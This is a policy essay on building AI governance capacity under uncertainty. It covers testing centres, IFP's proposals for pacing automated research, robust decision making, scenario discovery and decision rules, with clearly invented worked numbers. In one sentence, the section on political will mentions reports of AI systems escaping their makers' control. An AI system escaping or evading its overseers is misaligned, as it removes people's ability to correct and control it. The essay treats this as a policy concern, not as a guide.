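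Other measures would keep the law adaptable. Winter and Bullock want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a rule covers, because agencies can update the definition faster. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also recommend rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and oppose federal laws that would cancel state AI rules before Congress has replacements.

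Winter and Bullock claim that all this would impose negligible burdens on AI companies and have a negligible effect on innovation. The evidence is strongest for reporting. They calculate that the Biden administration's proposed rule would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. When the government asked for comments, the companies proposed changes to the details but didn't object to the principle. Companies usually complain about burdensome rules, so this is some evidence that the burden would have been small.

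The claim is weaker for security and for audits, which the essay calls "not quite as light-touch". Protecting a model against a foreign intelligence service may mean new buildings, slower work and fewer people with access. A company can avoid these burdens by ignoring a voluntary standard, but then its models are no better protected.

Taxpayers would bear the main cost, and the strategy is radical in how large that cost could be. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay the cost a thousand times over. This argument is too general, because a supporter of almost any AI policy could make it. It also doesn't help a ministry choose between two measures that compete for the same thirty testers. The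 case for spending more than $10 million is strong without this argument.

### What an option is worth

Building capacity is like buying an option, which is the right to do something later without having to do it. An example with invented numbers, in millions, shows where the option's value comes from.

There is a 30% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and everyone learns whether it is in the second of two periods. Dangerous AI causes 1,000 of damage unless strict rules are in force. Strict rules reduce benefits by 400, whether or not AI is dangerous. In the first period, the ministry can impose the rules, do nothing, or spend 50 building the capacity to impose them in the second. If it does nothing, it will be unable to impose them in time.

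| Choice today | Cost if AI is dangerous (30%) | Cost if AI is safe (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose strict rules | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Build capacity and decide later | 450 | 50 | 170 |

Without the capacity, the ministry's lowest expected cost is 300. If the capacity were free, the expected cost would be 120, since the ministry would impose the rules only when AI turned out to be dangerous. The option is therefore worth 180 and costs 50.

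The strategy remains the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 8% and 88%. That range covers the estimates of most people who argue about AI, which is the strategy's main attraction.

The capacity to decide later is valuable only if the ministry could learn something in time that would change its decision. The example also assumes that nothing goes wrong in the first period, which supporters of immediate regulation deny. Suppose a separate disaster, costing another 1,000, could happen before the second period, and only strict rules today would prevent it. If the chance of that disaster is above 23%, imposing the rules now has the lowest expected cost.

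### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI systems that do AI research. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of that research. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing it down, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. That option would also take a long time to prepare, because no government can yet reliably check what another country's data centres are doing.

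The think tank IFP responded in August with a report that breaks the letter into three claims: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks. The letter gave little evidence for any of these claims, so IFP looked for its own.

IFP found the most support for the first claim. In one open-ended project on AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In August, however, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in what AI could do. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which makes the claim more credible. The evidence on the other two claims was mostly qualitative, and IFP concluded that it could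 not rule them out.

Under its version of pacing, experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research, to society's defences, or to spreading existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than today.

Until then, IFP recommends only policies that meet five criteria. They should:

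1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third describes what planners call a low-regret measure. The report then proposes 23 measures in seven areas.

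| Area | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish data on how far they have automated research; Congress requires disclosure of risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, and protects whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | A bigger budget and more influence for CAISSI; clear roles for each agency; better intelligence on foreign AI and on threats to American companies |
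| Risk strategy | 1 | CAISSI writes guidelines for managing very rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | A joint body with industry; shared test hardware; prizes; a data centre whose use outsiders can check; public research programmes; intelligence on where computing power is |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger cybersecurity; stronger defences against pathogens |
| American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment; tighter controls on chips; action against copying models through their outputs; a record of chip sales; security guidelines for models; more electricity; easier construction of data centres |
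| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China; joint work among national AI institutes |

Verification is the clearest example of why starting early matters. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit automated research, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors might put meters on a data centre to infer what kind of work it was doing, or rerun a small sample of its computations. None of these techniques is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP warns that without them, governments might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Better verification would give a future government an option between doing nothing and taking such drastic steps.

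The measures to extend the American lead fit the criteria less well. More electricity and data centres would probably help companies develop AI sooner, which lowers the chance that every other preparation will be ready in time. The think tank argues that a bigger lead gives a country more time, because a country that is well ahead has room to slow down. In August it estimated the lead over China at about eight months and thought that good policy might extend it to more than two years.

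If the United States used the extra 16 months to delay the most dangerous research, a five-year project's chance of being ready would rise from 80% to about 87% on Ord's figures. That would require the lead to grow and the government to slow companies down once they are ahead. Sebastian Raschka calculated that by December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best public American ones.

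### Misuse and decay

A government that can regulate AI may do so badly or too soon. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise officials won't see problems that aren't there. In the two-period example, the capacity to regulate is no longer worth building if the chance that officials would use it to impose strict rules on safe AI is above 46%, which someone with a very low opinion of regulators might believe.

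Deliberate abuse is more worrying, because a government might use its power over AI to punish opponents or keep itself in office. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their proposed safeguards include oversight by elected bodies and a ban on officials using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

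They also argue that an agency that is good at testing models has little opportunity to oppress anyone. That is mostly right, but a government could use test results to favour certain companies, or hide them to avoid bad news. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings, while others think the closer connection might bring it more money. The ministry could reduce the risk by having a separate body publish test results, so that no minister can quietly withhold them.

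Capacity can also decay before anyone needs it, as staff leave, equipment ages and plans go out of date. Egan and colleagues point out that America's national plan for responding to cyberattacks went eight years without a substantive revision. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the two-period example, a 50% chance that the capacity has decayed by the second period raises the expected cost of building it from 170 to 260, which makes building only slightly better than doing nothing.

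Regular work is the best protection against decay. Testers who examine every new model this year will know how to examine a dangerous one in 2031, and their results are useful in the meantime. A reserve of experts who meet only in an emergency will probably decay faster, so it needs exercises and an up-to-date list of who is willing to come. The ministry should add the cost of this upkeep to c in the readiness calculation, which makes very early starts somewhat less attractive.

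### Does it suit the AI companies?

Avoiding strict rules for now is convenient for the companies that would have to obey them. In a September letter to US Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government rather than the companies should set those standards (ARI, 2026).

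Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway and go on campaigning for more. This works if a modest law leaves room for a stronger one, but it may not. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and they warn that it would probably neither reverse a broad federal ban on state AI rules nor pass much else after it. A weak federal safety law could use up the same rare chance to legislate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic has been circulating could forestall stronger regulation in this way.

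The essay also defended its modest measures as the politically realistic ones. In April, it said a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. In its August report, IFP wrote that New York had paused permits for the largest new data centres and that 14 states were considering moratoria. Congress now has three serious bills on advanced AI, one of which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. None has passed, but it is no longer obvious that stricter rules are politically unrealistic.

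The objection applies strongly to any law that limits future rules, but much less to hiring testers or protecting whistleblowers. The ministry can support a transparency law as long as it leaves parliament and regional governments free to go further. The ministry should also write down what evidence would lead it to regulate, because if it only promises to act "when it becomes clear", it can easily postpone acting.

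### When political will is the constraint

Hardly anyone in American politics publicly opposes better testing of AI. Winter and Bullock list OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump's AI Action Plan among its supporters. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill to put the testing centre into law and authorise its funding. In November the centre was still getting $10 million a year. When a cheap measure has such wide support and doesn't happen, a shortage of good proposals is unlikely to be the reason, so a 24th measure from a think tank would probably add almost nothing.

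Political will can grow quickly after an alarming event, however, as it did this autumn after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. It may also fade within months. A government that waits for public demand before it starts designing an inspectorate could miss the opportunity, or pass whatever bill is already available.

Officials can do much of the work before there is political will for it. They can draft the law, choose a site, agree with universities on lending staff and start security checks on people willing to join. Suppose parliament refuses to act for two years. If the ministry does nothing until then and starts a five-year project, the chance of being ready is about 71% on Ord's figures. If it uses the two years to cut the remaining work to three years, the chance is 80%, the same as if parliament had agreed today.

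## Testing policies against many futures

Officials waiting for parliament can also use the time to find out which conditions would make their plan fail. The most systematic method is robust decision making (RDM), which RAND researchers have developed since the 1990s. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions.

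### The steps of robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert and colleagues sort what matters to a decision into four groups. Policy levers are the actions available now. Uncertainties are facts about the future that the planner can't control. Measures are the standards people will use to judge the outcome, and different people may use different ones. Relationships, usually expressed as a computer model, determine how well each policy does on each measure as the uncertainties vary. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertainties, run through one version of the model.

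An RDM study then has five steps:

1. The planners and the people their decision affects agree on what belongs in each group. They don't have to agree on which values are likely.
2. Analysts run every proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They look for conditions that the failures of each policy have in common.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions and run them again, often several times.
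5. They show the decision-makers what each surviving policy gains and gives up.

The ministry could do a small version of this for its testing centre in a spreadsheet. Suppose it is unsure about three things (the numbers are again invented). Dangerous systems could first appear in any year from 2027 to 2046. Good testing might avert 50, 150, 300, 600 or 1,200 million in damage. AI companies might give the testers full access to their models or refuse it, in which case the centre would avert only a quarter as much. Combining 20 years, five levels of damage and two kinds of access gives 200 futures.

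The centre costs 100 million and runs from 2031 to 2040. If the ministry counts the plan as a failure whenever it costs more than the damage it averts, the plan fails in 140 of the 200 futures.

The 70% is the share of listed futures in which the plan fails, not the probability that it will fail, because the ministry listed each year once without claiming that all the years were equally likely. If it had stopped the list at 2040, the plan would have failed in 80 of 140 futures, or 57%. Since the share depends on which futures the analyst includes, the ministry learns more from looking at which futures the plan fails in.

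### Scenario discovery

Analysts call the search for those conditions scenario discovery. They look for a short description, such as "companies refuse access", that picks out many of the failures and few of the successes. Two numbers show how good a description is:

coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures

density = failures that fit the description ÷ all futures that fit it

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Density | Coverage |
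|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems appear before 2031 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 29% |
| Dangerous systems appear after 2040 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 43% |
| Companies refuse access | 100 | 80 | 80% | 57% |
| Companies refuse access and testing could avert 300 million at most | 60 | 60 | 100% | 43% |

The description "refused access" covers more of the failures than any other here, but the plan still succeeds in a fifth of the futures that fit it. Adding a second condition raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 43%. Analysts usually face this trade-off, and they also have to keep the description short enough for a minister to remember.

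A person can find these patterns by eye among three uncertainties, but needs an algorithm for 30. A common one, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts away a thin slice that contains few failures. This produces a series of smaller groups with an increasingly high share of failures, and the analyst picks one that people can understand.

If parliament obliged companies to give access, the ministry's plan would fail in 120 futures instead of 140. The improvement is smaller than the table might suggest because many of the futures with refused access also fail for other reasons. The small team in a borrowed laboratory does much better, failing in only 74 futures. It costs 12 million, averts 140 million, compared with 300 million for the full centre, and could work from 2027 to 2040. In 60 of its 74 failures, dangerous systems appear after 2040, and the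 ministry never loses more than the 12 million it spent.

But the small team gains much less than the full centre in the futures where testing matters most. If dangerous systems appear in 2035, companies cooperate and testing could avert 1,200 million, the full centre gains 1,100 million and the small team 548 million. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that future, so choosing the team would leave the ministry with a regret of 552 million. Scenario discovery can't settle whether fewer and cheaper failures are worth the smaller gain, because the answer depends on the rule the ministry uses to rank policies.

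### A policy that passed three scenarios

Many planners test a policy against only three or four scenarios. Lempert and colleagues used a simple model of the world's economy, population and pollution over the 21st century to show how badly this can mislead them.

They began with 16 fixed policies. Each sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output by zero, one, two or four percentage points, with the amount set separately for rich and poor countries. Environmental researchers had already published three well-known families of scenarios, in which the world carries on much as before, slides into barbarism or adopts less materialistic values. In the model's versions of all three, a modest policy of one extra point everywhere did well on all four of the team's measures, and in the second it replaced the slide into barbarism with ordinary growth.

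The same policy failed badly when tested across the full range of futures. On a measure that included the environment worldwide, it did far too little whenever economies grew faster than they cleaned up. Even a slightly different version of the barbarism scenario made it fail. A crash programme worked in those futures but wasted money in the ones where pollution was falling anyway. Each of the 16 policies failed across a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

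The team then tried policies that adjust each year to meet a pollution target. One looked robust until a computer search, launched from 500 random starting points, found a future in which reducing pollution in poor countries cost ten times as much as in the past. Meeting the target in that future wrecked those countries' economies. When the team capped annual costs at 1% of national income, the policy did well in nearly every future, though a further search found one in which it failed.

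A sceptic could object that a determined search will always find a future that defeats a policy. Somebody then has to decide whether that future is plausible enough to worry about, which brings back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. This is largely true, and Lempert and colleagues did bring probabilities back at the end. But they calculated how likely the bad futures would have to be before a rival policy became the better choice, rather than guessing how likely those futures were.

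That question is easier for a divided cabinet to answer. Anna and Boris only have to judge whether the probability of one particular kind of future is above or below a stated figure, and they may agree on that even if they disagree about the probability for each year from 2027 onwards.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres in seven American states, and Mexico has a right to some of its water. The states divided the river's water in 1922 and now face growing demand and a warming climate that may shrink the supply. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) describes a study of the following 50 years, which the seven states jointly funded and ran with the US Bureau of Reclamation, the agency that manages the river's main dams. The bureau first had RAND try RDM in a pilot project,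 then used it for the full study.

The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. The flows came from historical records, tree rings or similar evidence of older climates, and climate models. The bureau's planning model simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month to 2060. Two of the main measures were whether the upper states let enough water through to the lower ones and whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

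Under existing management, the system failed on both measures in many futures. Scenario discovery produced a fairly simple description of the lower states' failures. Lake Mead was in danger if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Similar conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so they were not just a product of the climate models. The upper states' failures came mostly in futures where climate change steadily reduced the flow.

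The states and other interested groups then put together four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation by farms and cities. One package focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined the two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. In the model, managers added the next measure in the package whenever reservoir levels or river flow fell too low.

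In the futures with declining supply, the reliability and all-inclusive packages kept Lake Mead out of danger most often and cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well, but its cost was lower and more predictable, at $4.75–5.25 billion. The common package avoided the controversial measures and limited costs, but it reduced the danger less.

After the study, the states and the bureau began developing measures that had shown little regret across the futures. The groups could support these measures without first agreeing on how dry the century would be. Anna, Boris and Clara reached much the same kind of agreement about the small testing team.

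The study also found many futures in which none of the four packages was enough, so even the most robust package could be inadequate. In a 2015 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Bloom calculated that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is around 30%, the region will probably need more drastic changes, such as water markets and different pricing.

It is hard to know how much the exercise helped, because nobody can observe the same drought without it. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the drought as unexpectedly long and severe, and traces the bureau's interest in planning for deep uncertainty to the 2012 study. An agency that keeps using a method for ten years presumably finds it useful, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of results.

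The original simulations took two computer clusters many months. By late 2014, a supercomputer could do an equivalent analysis during a workshop's lunch break. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to prevent a similar study of AI policy.

### Twenty policies for Europe

A much simpler kind of test has reached AI policy. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, looks for policies that would serve Europe well however AI develops. It uses five scenarios:

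- Plateau: progress slows and AI spreads widely.
- Big AI: a few companies control the best systems.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for military and economic advantage.
- Diplomacy: an accident or strong evidence of danger leads to international agreements.
- Takeoff: AI systems automate their own research.

CFG started with more than 40 policies. Evaluators judged each policy's urgency, difficulty, potential political support and robustness across the scenarios. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each policy and voted for their personal top ten. CFG kept the 20 policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious drawbacks in particular scenarios.

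Three of the 20 show what the results look like.

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Create zones with fast permits for AI data centres | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
| Prepare the tax system for a loss of income from labour | Less urgent | Important | Important | Useful | Critical |

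Hiring experts is the most convincing of these. A government that can't judge what AI systems do will struggle in any of the five futures, and one that hires too many experts can fairly easily let some go. CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI. The report didn't mention language models, and it was published three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

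The case for the data-centre zones is less clear. CFG points out that they need little public money, because private companies build only if they expect enough demand. But it also warns that too much public investment in computing could bring poor returns and a political backlash. An RDM study would look for how far demand or the price of computing has to fall before the investment becomes a mistake. CFG's ratings mainly show how much a policy would matter in each scenario, not when it would fail.

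The ratings also come from expert judgement rather than simulation. Experts can notice things that a model leaves out, such as national pride or a minister's ambitions. But they may share blind spots, and nobody can change one assumption and rerun their reasoning, as the bureau could with its river model. A test with only five scenarios could also miss failures, as happened with the policy that passed three environmental scenarios and then failed in a close variant of one of them.

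Another of CFG's claims is hard to reconcile with robustness. It says its 20 policies work as a system, governments should not pick and choose among them, and partial adoption risks producing "fragmented capabilities" instead of partial results. But partial adoption is by far the most likely future. The policies need action from European institutions, 27 national governments or both, and CFG itself rates the political prospects of some as low, including the unified capital market, which it lists among its most urgent.

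If each policy independently had a 90% chance of adoption, Europe would have only a 12% chance of adopting all 20, and a 53% chance of adopting all six that CFG treats as prerequisites for the rest. If the package needs every part, it would fail in most political futures, however well it copes with different technological ones.

CFG probably overstates how much the policies depend on one another. Governments would benefit from AI experts even if they didn't reform their capital markets. A more useful test would be to remove one or two policies at a time and see what the rest could still achieve. European governments could then begin with the measures worth having on their own.

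### The British scenarios

In June, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gave British officials a set of futures to test their policies against. The office developed its first set in 2023, starting from five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It ruled out those that made little sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new edition uses much the same method with six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, who controls it and who can use it, security, adoption, the loss of jobs and international cooperation.

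In two of the new scenarios, AI progress slows. "Slow Burn" brings little disruption, while in "Open Frontier" AI spreads widely and security measures struggle to contain the harm. In another two, progress continues at today's pace, and workers adapt in one while many lose their jobs in the other. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at almost every cognitive task by 2030, and safety suffers as countries and companies race.

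The Government Office for Science wants each department to test draft policies against the scenarios and ask what each scenario would mean for its area. Departments can also use the scenarios to prepare for shocks and look for early warnings. The scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can add a proposed policy and consider what it would change. They are meant as a common starting point, which should make it harder for two departments to plan for incompatible futures without noticing.

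Spending an afternoon on these scenarios could help the ministry find weaknesses in its plans. In "Open Frontier", anybody can download capable models, so a legal right to inspect a company's systems would miss many of the dangerous ones. In "Take-Off", the centre would open after the systems it should have tested had already arrived. But the scenarios stop in 2030 and the centre would run from 2031 to 2040, so they can't show whether the centre would be worth having.

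The office doesn't say how likely each scenario is. A department therefore can't prepare only for the most likely one, but it can spend most of its time on whichever suits its existing plans. In a slide presentation, Lempert (2020) lists bias, vagueness and a weak connection to actual decisions among the common faults of expert-written scenarios, and recommends deriving scenarios from the analysis of a policy. The British scenarios have to serve every department, so they can't focus on what would make any one policy fail. The office encourages departments to write more specific versions, and a search for such failures could start with those.

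### Why AI policy is harder to simulate than a river

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI policy, with simulated futures and a systematic search for failures. Even *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, which calls for robust rules, doesn't test any.

One difficulty is the number of possible futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, estimates that people can reason through combinations of at most about four to six uncertainties. In a paper on European competition law, Hua and Belfield had five uncertainties that combined into 486 futures, so they considered each uncertainty separately. That approach can miss important interactions. For example, a late arrival of AGI may be better than an early one if AI is hard to make safe, but worse if it is easy.

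Kilian and colleagues studied 14 uncertainties whose possible outcomes combine in 15,116,544 ways. They used a computer to reduce these combinations to four scenarios, but relied on experts' forecasts to decide which combinations belonged together. Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios are therefore only as good a guide to the future as those forecasts.

Simulation would deal with the numbers if people agreed on a model. The seven states could argue about how much rain would fall while accepting the bureau's model of how it would affect the reservoirs. People who study AI disagree about the model itself, including whether automated research would make progress explode or level off. Jones and Tonetti's model of economic growth could generate thousands of futures, but it doesn't include testing centres, cyberattacks or laws.

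RDM analysts have worked with poor models before. One early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The team kept only the 1,611 futures in which the model reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous half-century. Greenhouse gas emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across those futures. Even so, the team found that a combination of taxes and subsidies was the most robust policy.

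An AI study could also run each policy through several rival models. But historical data would narrow the possibilities much less, because there is no half-century record of transformative AI for the models to reproduce. Analysts would have to set many of the ranges by judgement, and a critic could fairly object that the result depends on the ranges they chose.

Even thousands of futures may leave out the one that happens. Seventy-four commentators described American life in the 1990s for an exhibition in Chicago in 1893. One correctly expected businesses to communicate electronically, and another thought that three hours would make a long working day. Nobody at the time could have known which to believe. Lempert's team asked a group of colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, then added these to the model and tested their policies again. This step takes little effort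 and is worth copying, though it still depends on somebody thinking of the right surprise.

Britain's Government Office for Science had to rewrite all the evidence behind its 2023 scenarios within three years, but found that its list of uncertainties needed only small changes. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the ministry may be better at listing what could vary than at predicting what will happen.

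Another problem is that AI policies can change which future happens, whereas the states' plans have little effect on how much rain falls in the Rocky Mountains. A plan to build AI data centres might alarm a rival country into building more of its own, and strict testing might persuade companies to release their models from somewhere else. A policy can therefore improve the outcome in every scenario and still make things worse overall, because it makes the worse scenarios more likely.

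Suppose an arms race would cost Europe 500 billion, and a new computing programme would leave Europe 20 billion better off whether or not the race happens. A table of scenarios would show the programme as the better choice in every column. But if the programme also raises the chance of an arms race from 30% to 40%, the expected loss from the race grows by 50 billion, and Europe ends up 30 billion worse off on average. CFG recognises that today's choices affect which futures are possible, but rating a policy separately in each scenario can't capture that effect.

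Analysts can handle this by modeling the rival's reaction rather than listing it among the uncertainties. The study then has to include how governments and companies respond to one another, which is among the things people understand least. At a minimum, the ministry should ask which future each policy makes more likely, as well as how the policy would perform in that future.

The ministry can't yet simulate what AI will do to society. Until better simulation models exist, it will learn more from simulating its own testing centre over ten years, varying the number of new AI models, the time each test takes and the number of testers who leave for better-paid jobs. If the centre falls too far behind to catch up whenever a fifth of its testers leave in a year, the ministry can raise their pay or train more of them before the centre opens.

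## Choosing between the best plan on average and the most robust plan

The ministry can learn from tests like these how each policy performs in each future, but it still has to choose a policy. Several methods of choosing sound sensible but can lead to different choices.

Suppose the ministry is choosing among four policies and considers three possible arrival dates for transformative AI. A crash programme spends the whole budget on emergency measures that are ready within two years. Waiting for evidence spends almost nothing until the date is clearer. Slow institution-building creates a full inspectorate and testing centre by the early 2030s. Staged preparation starts with a small team and draft laws, then expands in steps. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how well the country copes. A real study would take them from simulations or expert judgement.

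| Policy | AI arrives in 2028 | 2034 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Wait for evidence | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Slow institution-building | 15 | 75 | 85 |
| Staged preparation | 50 | 65 | 65 |

A ministry that planned only for 2034 would choose slow institution-building, which would score 15 if AI arrived in 2028. The ministry can reject waiting, because slow institution-building scores higher for all three dates, but it needs a rule to choose among the other three plans.

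### Four decision rules

Let V(a, s) be the score of policy a in future s, and P(s) the probability of that future.

**Expected value** weights each score by its probability and adds up the results. The planner picks the policy with the highest total:

maximise Σ P(s) × V(a, s)

**Maximin**, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, uses no probabilities and considers only each policy's worst score:

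maximise [lowest V(a, s) over all s]

Maximin can be extremely cautious. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines finding some envelopes on a doorstep and being allowed to open only one. One holds either $201 or $202. Another holds one of six amounts, five of them above $100,000 and the sixth $2. Someone following maximin would pick the first envelope because the second might hold $2.

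**Minimax regret**, from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

regret(a, s) = [highest score any policy gets in s] − V(a, s)

minimise [largest regret(a, s) over all s]

**Satisficing** sets a standard k and counts the futures in which a policy meets it:

maximise [number of futures in which V(a, s) ≥ k]

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean stopping a search at the first option that is good enough. Planners who speak of "robust satisficing" compare all the options side by side. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends asking what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that produces it in the widest set of circumstances.

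| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret | Dates with a score of at least 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 20 | 65 | 1 |
| Wait for evidence | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| Slow institution-building | 15 | 55 | 2 |
| Staged preparation | 50 | 20 | 3 |

Staged preparation wins under all three rules that ignore probabilities, although it isn't the best policy for any of the three dates.

The satisficing result depends on the standard. If the ministry required a score of 55, staged preparation and slow institution-building would tie, each meeting the standard on two dates. If it required 70, staged preparation would fail on every date. An official who sets the standard after seeing the scores can therefore often choose the winner. The ministry should set the standard beforehand, perhaps at the level below which hospitals or power supplies would start to fail.

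### When the robust plan is also the best on average

Let p be the probability that AI arrives in 2028, and suppose that 2034 and 2045 are equally likely otherwise. The expected scores are:

- crash programme: 30 + 40p
- slow institution-building: 80 − 65p
- staged preparation: 65 − 15p

| Policy | p = 0 | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 30 | 38 | 50 | 62 |
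| Slow institution-building | 80 | 67 | 47.5 | 28 |
| Staged preparation | 65 | 62 | 57.5 | 53 |

Staged preparation has the highest expected score when p is between 30% and about 64%. Slow institution-building scores highest below that range, and the crash programme scores highest above it. When p is close to zero, the ministry's expected score is 15 points lower if it chooses the robust plan instead of slow institution-building.

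### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian decision theorists hold that a rational planner should put a probability on every future, revise them as evidence comes in, and maximise expected value. On this view, the ministry should have used a broad probability distribution instead of planning for 2034 alone. A planner who gave 2028 a 40% chance would choose staged preparation without any special rule. The philosopher John Broome gives similar advice about climate change, where the evidence also leaves many probabilities open. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), he tells policymakers to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

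Rules that ignore probabilities can sacrifice a lot of average performance. Maximin selects staged preparation whether the chance of arrival in 2028 is 60% or 1%. At 1%, the ministry would give up more than 14 points on average to guard against a 2028 arrival that almost certainly won't happen.

A Bayesian can also be cautious by changing the scores rather than the rule. If an unprepared country would suffer a catastrophe in 2028, 15 is the wrong score for slow institution-building. With a score of −100, staged preparation is better on average whenever p is above 9%.

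For a single planner with a definite probability, these arguments are hard to answer. The replies concern planners who don't have one.

### When the decision-makers disagree

If p is 20%, as in Erdil's forecast, slow institution-building comes out ahead by 5 points. If p is 50%, a little below Kokotajlo's figure, staged preparation comes out ahead by 10. A cabinet divided between the two forecasts is deadlocked in the same way as Anna and Boris.

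The cabinet can use regret to discuss a compromise without settling whose forecast is right. A policy's average regret can't exceed its largest regret, whatever probabilities someone uses. So no cabinet member can expect to lose more than 20 points by accepting staged preparation instead of their own favourite policy. The limit is 55 points for slow institution-building and 65 for the crash programme.

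A Bayesian could accept all this as advice on bargaining. It shows that staged preparation is easier to agree on, which may be most of a cabinet's problem, but not that anyone's expected-value calculation was wrong.

### When one person has no exact probability

A minister might think the chance that transformative AI will arrive in 2028 is somewhere between 20% and 50%, and have no grounds for narrowing that range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, robust decision making is motivated by the worry that a policy that is best under the minister's best guess could be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

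The minister can think of the range as a committee in which each member holds one of its probabilities. Members whose probability is below 30% prefer slow institution-building, and those above 30% prefer staged preparation. Both policies are allowed if the minister may choose any policy that at least one member ranks first, but neither is allowed if every member must rank it first. The minister could instead choose the policy whose lowest expected score across the committee is highest. That policy is staged preparation, but Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule gives the most extreme member too much power.

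They offer a qualified defence of robust satisficing based on voting. Suppose the committee members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each member votes for one policy. The crash programme wins with 36% of the votes, ahead of staged preparation with 34% and slow institution-building with 30%. But it wins only because the other two policies split the vote. Almost two thirds of the members prefer staged preparation to the crash programme, and if slow institution-building were off the ballot, its supporters would switch to staged preparation, which would win easily.

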